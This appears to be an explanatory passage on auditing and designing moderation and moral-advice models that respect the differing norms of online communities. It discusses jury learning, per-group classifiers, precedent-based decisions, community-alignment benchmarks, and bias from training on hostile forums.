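Collecting judgments on a sample of comments is affordable. Koshy and colleagues paid $7.50 for 40 judgments in the first session of their simulation with Reddit users. At that rate, having 100 people judge each of 300 comments would cost about $5,600 before fees. It would take 750 people if each judged 40 comments.

| Method | What it needs to know | Bias that remains |
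|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | How each group voted, and its share of the population | Silent people who differ from voters in their own group |
| Bridging | Each rater's past ratings | People who never rate, and divisions that the model can't see |
| Venire | Which moderator made each past decision | Norms that the moderators share but others don't |
| Outside survey | Judgments from a sample of the population on a sample of comments | People who refuse surveys, and unusual comments |

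An auditor who has only Reddit's downloaded comments and scores can use just the last of these methods. With the moderators' help, the auditor can also use Venire. Weighting and bridging require individual votes, which only Reddit has.

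## Keeping different groups' norms apart in the model

Even after correcting the votes, developers usually combine them into one label per comment. A comment that insulted 95% of a small ethnic group but only 30% of everyone else would then be labeled acceptable, because the small group has little effect on the average. A model that keeps the two groups' judgments separate can learn both. An auditor can use the same separation to test whether the groups' norms differ.

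### Training on one group's labels and testing on another's

The auditor has both groups label the same comments, trains one classifier on each group's labels, and tests both classifiers on both sets of labels. The error rates in this table are invented.

| | Errors on group A's labels | Errors on group B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group A | 10% | 25% |
| Trained on group B | 22% | 12% |

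The classifiers average an 11% error rate on their own group's labels and 23.5% on the other group's. The 12.5-point difference estimates the error added by applying one group's norms to the other. Using all four cells matters because one group's labels may be harder to predict, which raises the errors in a whole column.

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, ran this test on men and women. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten paid workers. They trained ten simple word-counting classifiers on men's ratings and ten on women's. This table shows the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

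| | Toxic according to men | Toxic according to women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Trained on women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

The average is 44.5% for both the classifiers' own gender and the other, so training on a gender's own ratings gave no advantage. Both kinds of classifier did worse on women's ratings, possibly because fewer women had rated each comment, which made their average noisier. Binns and colleagues say the classifiers wrongly flagged more comments by women's standards, but these figures show that they missed more. They chose gender because it was easy to sample and didn't intend to draw general conclusions about it. They also argue that no classifier can be neutral about offence, which may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

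In *Suum Cuique*, Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) compared communities by their language instead of their ratings. They trained five classifiers to recognise comments from Native American, Hispanic, Hawaiian, South Asian and African American subreddits. They reasoned that communities discourage offensive language, so a comment that sounds typical of a community is unlikely to offend its members. If a dataset labels many such comments offensive, it may be biased against that community.

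In one collection, 45.5% of the tweets that annotators had labeled sexist sounded typical of the African American subreddits. By comparison, 7% to 14% of ordinary comments from the other four communities did. The best baseline would be the inoffensive tweets in the same collection. If 45% of those also sounded typical of the African American subreddits, the labels would show no bias of this kind.

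The researchers also asked two South Asian Reddit users to read 78 typical-sounding comments that existing classifiers had flagged. Both users rejected the flag for 60 of them, including a complaint about biryani that contained a swear word. Two African American users both rejected the flag for only 27 of 80 comments and both agreed with it for 31. Sounding typical of a group is therefore an unreliable sign that a comment is acceptable to its members, though four readers are too few to measure how unreliable it is.

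Researchers have since changed both designs. Some model individual raters instead of whole groups, and others give a language model a community's past decisions, which can avoid training a classifier for each group.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgments count even after the ratings have been collected. Its model learns to predict how each of thousands of raters would rate a new comment, based on the comment's text, the rater's past ratings and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

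Suppose the system predicts that men would rate the clambake joke from r/AskHistorians 0.6 on average, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, and that women would rate it 1.5. A jury's average of 1 or more counts as toxic. With eight men and four women, the average is

(8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.9

and the joke is not toxic. With six of each, it is

(6 × 0.6 + 6 × 1.5) / 12 = 1.05

and the joke is toxic. Seven men and five women would give 0.975, so two seats have to change hands to reverse the decision. The system can search for this smallest change automatically, which tells the developer how much a decision depends on the jury.

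Filling the jury seats in proportion to the population has much the same effect as weighting. But the developer can also give extra seats to the people a comment is about and vary the jury by subject.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts one rating per comment for everyone. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. Among the racial groups tested, the error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

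Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. In the 16 juries the researchers could analyse, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters. These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, and the reversals tended to be on comments that raters disagreed about. However, the standard classifier was also less accurate than the jury model, so some decisions may have changed for that reason. Running the jury model with the original mix of raters would show how many changed because of the moderators' choices.

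### Reproducing how people divide

A jury still ends in a single verdict. For moral advice, a developer may instead want the model's answers to divide as people do.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with r/AmItheAsshole. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept individual commenters' verdicts, not just the winning one. To make the forum harder for models to recognise, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language and dropped every retelling that it could still trace to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, about 32 each, and probably excluded the disputes most typical of the forum.

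The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given. If 60% of commenters found the behaviour acceptable and 90% of the model's answers did, the gap was 30 percentage points. The average gap was about 25 points for GPT models and 22 for a panel of different models. The gap was small when commenters nearly all agreed, but grew to about 34 points for GPT models on the most divisive dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the models often repeated the same verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Telling them to answer as a person of a particular age and gender didn't help.

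The dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size, based on the share of commenters who took the majority's side, from 50–60% to 90–100%. If the majorities are spread evenly within each group, a model that gave each verdict half the time would be about 5 points off in the most divided group, 45 in the most united, and 25 overall. The GPT models therefore did no better on average than such a model, although they were further off on divided dilemmas than on united ones.

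Russo and colleagues reduced the gap with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each answer, it draws a few values at random, such as honesty or autonomy, and instructs the model to judge by them. Values that commenters mention more often on that topic are more likely to be drawn. Because the values change between answers, the verdicts vary too. The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, and in the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5.

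Flipping a coin would also score about 5 on the most divided dilemmas, so the overall figure of 8 is better evidence that the method works. But the researchers took the values from the same collection of comments they used for testing, and the gap could be larger for new dilemmas. The method also copies the forum's divisions, which may differ from the public's. Someone who asks a chatbot once will see only one of its varied answers. The researchers suggest giving several perspectives in a single reply, which would suit a question about shoes better than picking a verdict at random.

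### Combining other communities' moderators

Community-specific moderation needs past decisions, which new communities don't have. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried using decisions from other communities. They trained a separate small language model, or "expert", on comments from each of seven subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/politics and r/anime. When a new comment arrives, the system estimates which experts are most relevant, has each predict whether the comment should be removed, and combines the predictions. A second version has five experts that specialize in types of violation, such as incivility or spam, instead of communities.

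On 30 subreddits not used to train the experts, the best version using community experts reached an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best version using violation experts and 0.66 for one model trained on all seven communities together. The community experts were less consistent. In one setup, their scores ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch, while the violation experts' scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.69.

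Separate experts may have beaten the pooled model because they preserved the communities' differences, or because combining several models often improves accuracy by partly cancelling out their random errors. Training seven experts on random mixtures of the same comments would help to separate the two explanations. The community version also generally improved as more experts took part. If all seven vote with equal weight, the system removes whatever most of the seven communities would remove, regardless of which are most relevant.

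MoMoE also doesn't take a new comment's subreddit as input, so it can't learn that r/askdocs allows medical advice that r/bodyweightfitness forbids. It is better suited to giving a new community a starting point than to preserving unusual norms. When a community has its own data, the local expert usually does better. In r/changemyview, for example, the local expert scored 0.92 and the combined system 0.87. All these decisions come from the 2016–17 removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected.

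Keeping communities separate may matter less for upvotes, since Goyal and colleagues found in *VASTU* that local models were barely better than a pooled one.

### Deciding from a group's own precedents

A group's past decisions can also guide new ones without any training. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) borrows this idea from courts. Its system finds the 15 past cases most similar to a new one. A person or language model marks which of them are similar enough to count as precedents, and the new case gets the decision those precedents support.

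They compared this method with deciding from written rules, using three subreddits and two groups of people who had rated toxic posts. The table shows how many percentage points more often this method matched each group's recorded decisions than the written rules did.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |
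| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains for r/AmItheAsshole could be due to chance, but the other gains were statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less on r/AmItheAsshole because its moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases.

The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the same precedents, without having to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not clearly more accurate than decisions based on rules. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the precedents binding.

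This may be because people are inconsistent when they decide freely. But "accurate" here means matching the record, and members may disagree with that record, as they often did in r/ChangeMyView. If r/Games had a history of removing fair criticism, binding precedents would lead to more such removals. An auditor could treat it as a warning when members say that a precedent applies but reject the resulting decision, because they may object to the norm itself.

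### Benchmarks of community alignment

Newer benchmarks test whether one general-purpose model can follow the norms of many communities. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) uses 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/linux and r/windows, and checks whether a model changes its answer to suit each community. The 13 models tested fell well short of the human-aligned answers, especially on ideologically sensitive subjects.

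*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers 6,919 subreddits, with discussions from December 2020 to September 2025. A model reads a description of the community and a post, then must pick the reply the community liked best from about four options. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Newer models have since overtaken all 17. Giving models real conversations from the community improved results more than giving them a summary.

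It's hard to say how poor 40% is, because the right answers come from votes. Lin and Wei estimate each comment's upvotes and downvotes from its score and the upvote ratio of the post above it. If the post above the shoe comment had 90% upvotes and the comment had the same ratio, its score of 22 would mean about 25 upvotes and 3 downvotes, but it really had 41 and 19. The estimates also don't remove the advantage of early or prominent replies. An auditor should ask some members to take the same test. If they also scored about 40%, the models would be doing as well as the data allow.

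Another of the benchmark's tasks is to name the community that produced a set of votes. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but was almost as accurate when given only the text. It may therefore be identifying subreddits by the topics they discuss, with little grasp of what their members approve of. Using replies on the same subject from communities with opposite preferences would make topic a less useful clue.

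### Communities with little data

Lin and Wei found that models were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers. A common remedy is to combine a community's own data with data from others. If *n* is the number of local judgments and *k* is the weight given to the wider average, the estimate is

(*n* × local rate + *k* × wider rate) / (*n* + *k*)

Suppose members of a small community would remove 80% of a certain kind of joke, while other communities would remove 40%. With a *k* of 20, the estimate for the small community is 60% if it has 20 local judgments and about 79% if it has 980. Borrowing makes the estimate less noisy, but it also pulls it towards other communities' norms, and the pull is stronger the fewer local judgments the community has. A small group with unusual norms can therefore lose much of the difference that separating the groups was supposed to protect.

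Jury learning borrows in a similar way to predict raters with few ratings. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model can borrow too much, and their system does not fill jury seats from groups with too few raters. This avoids inventing a group's opinion, but leaves the group off the jury until someone collects more ratings. For a small group, an auditor may do better to ask 50 members about the comments on which the group is most likely to differ from others than to collect thousands of routine decisions.

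### Groups that disagree internally

Separating norms by group can hide divisions within a group, just as a pooled label hides divisions between groups. In the jury example, the women's average rating of 1.5 might mean that half of them rate the joke 0.5 and half rate it 2.5. If each of the six men rates it 0.6, the jury calls it toxic only when at least three of the six women come from the stricter half. That happens in about 66% of juries, so the official decision is "toxic", but about a third of juries with the same numbers of men and women would disagree. Jury learning shows this split to the developer, who should keep it with the label.

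Moderators on the same team also disagree. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, about 7% of all actions were part of disputes between human moderators with no bot involved. Language models also matched the final decision less often in disputed cases than in undisputed ones. Human moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, been moderators for 51 days longer than that colleague. The researchers see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but newcomers' reluctance to overrule their seniors could also explain it. A model trained on final decisions may therefore learn the senior moderators' norms more than those of the team as a whole.

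### Communities with hostile norms

A model can follow a community closely and still harm outsiders. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) trained copies of the small language model GPT-Neo on six online communities and asked each copy about various social groups. One community was r/NoNewNormal, which opposed COVID-19 restrictions and was later banned by Reddit. The table shows how positive the answers about three religious groups were, on a scale from −1 to 1.

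| Model | Christians | Jews | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before further training | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Trained on ChristianChat, a Christian forum | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Trained on Ummah, a Muslim forum | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trained on r/NoNewNormal | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Training on ChristianChat widened the gap between the model's attitudes toward Christians and Muslims from 0.13 to 0.24, while training on Ummah narrowed it to 0.03. These measurements are rough, because the software that scored the answers reacts to individual words and GPT-Neo is very small by current standards. The training text also records what members wrote, which may differ from what they approved of.

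Keeping norms separate at least makes such differences visible, whereas a pooled model would blend them. But a model tested on how well it matches r/NoNewNormal would score higher for sharing the community's hostility, so a developer also needs to test it against limits from outside the community, such as the base-model safeguards that Leibo and colleagues propose.

### When users follow different norms

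Having a separate model for each group doesn't settle which model to use. In a private conversation, the user might choose which community's norms apply, or the chatbot might explain that hosts in Osaka and Texas often expect different things. Neither works on a shared forum, where a comment either stays up for everyone or comes down for everyone. Letting users choose the norms also doesn't protect the people they talk about.

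A developer could have the model guess a user's community from the way they write, but the guess would often be wrong. The South Asian language classifier in *Suum Cuique* strongly matched 21% of comments from African American subreddits. Even a correct guess wouldn't show that the user shares the community's norms or wants to be judged by them.

Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of a jury and letting the people affected challenge it. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions, even though it chose both the jury and the cases sent to it. Publishing the make-up makes it easier to contest, but the developer still has to justify it, just as it would any other choice of reference population.

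An auditor can measure how much the choice of community or jury matters by running the model on the same comments with each plausible option. If 6 decisions in 100 change, people from all the affected groups can discuss those 6 in detail. If 40 change, no single default will suit most users, and the developer should consider offering separate versions.
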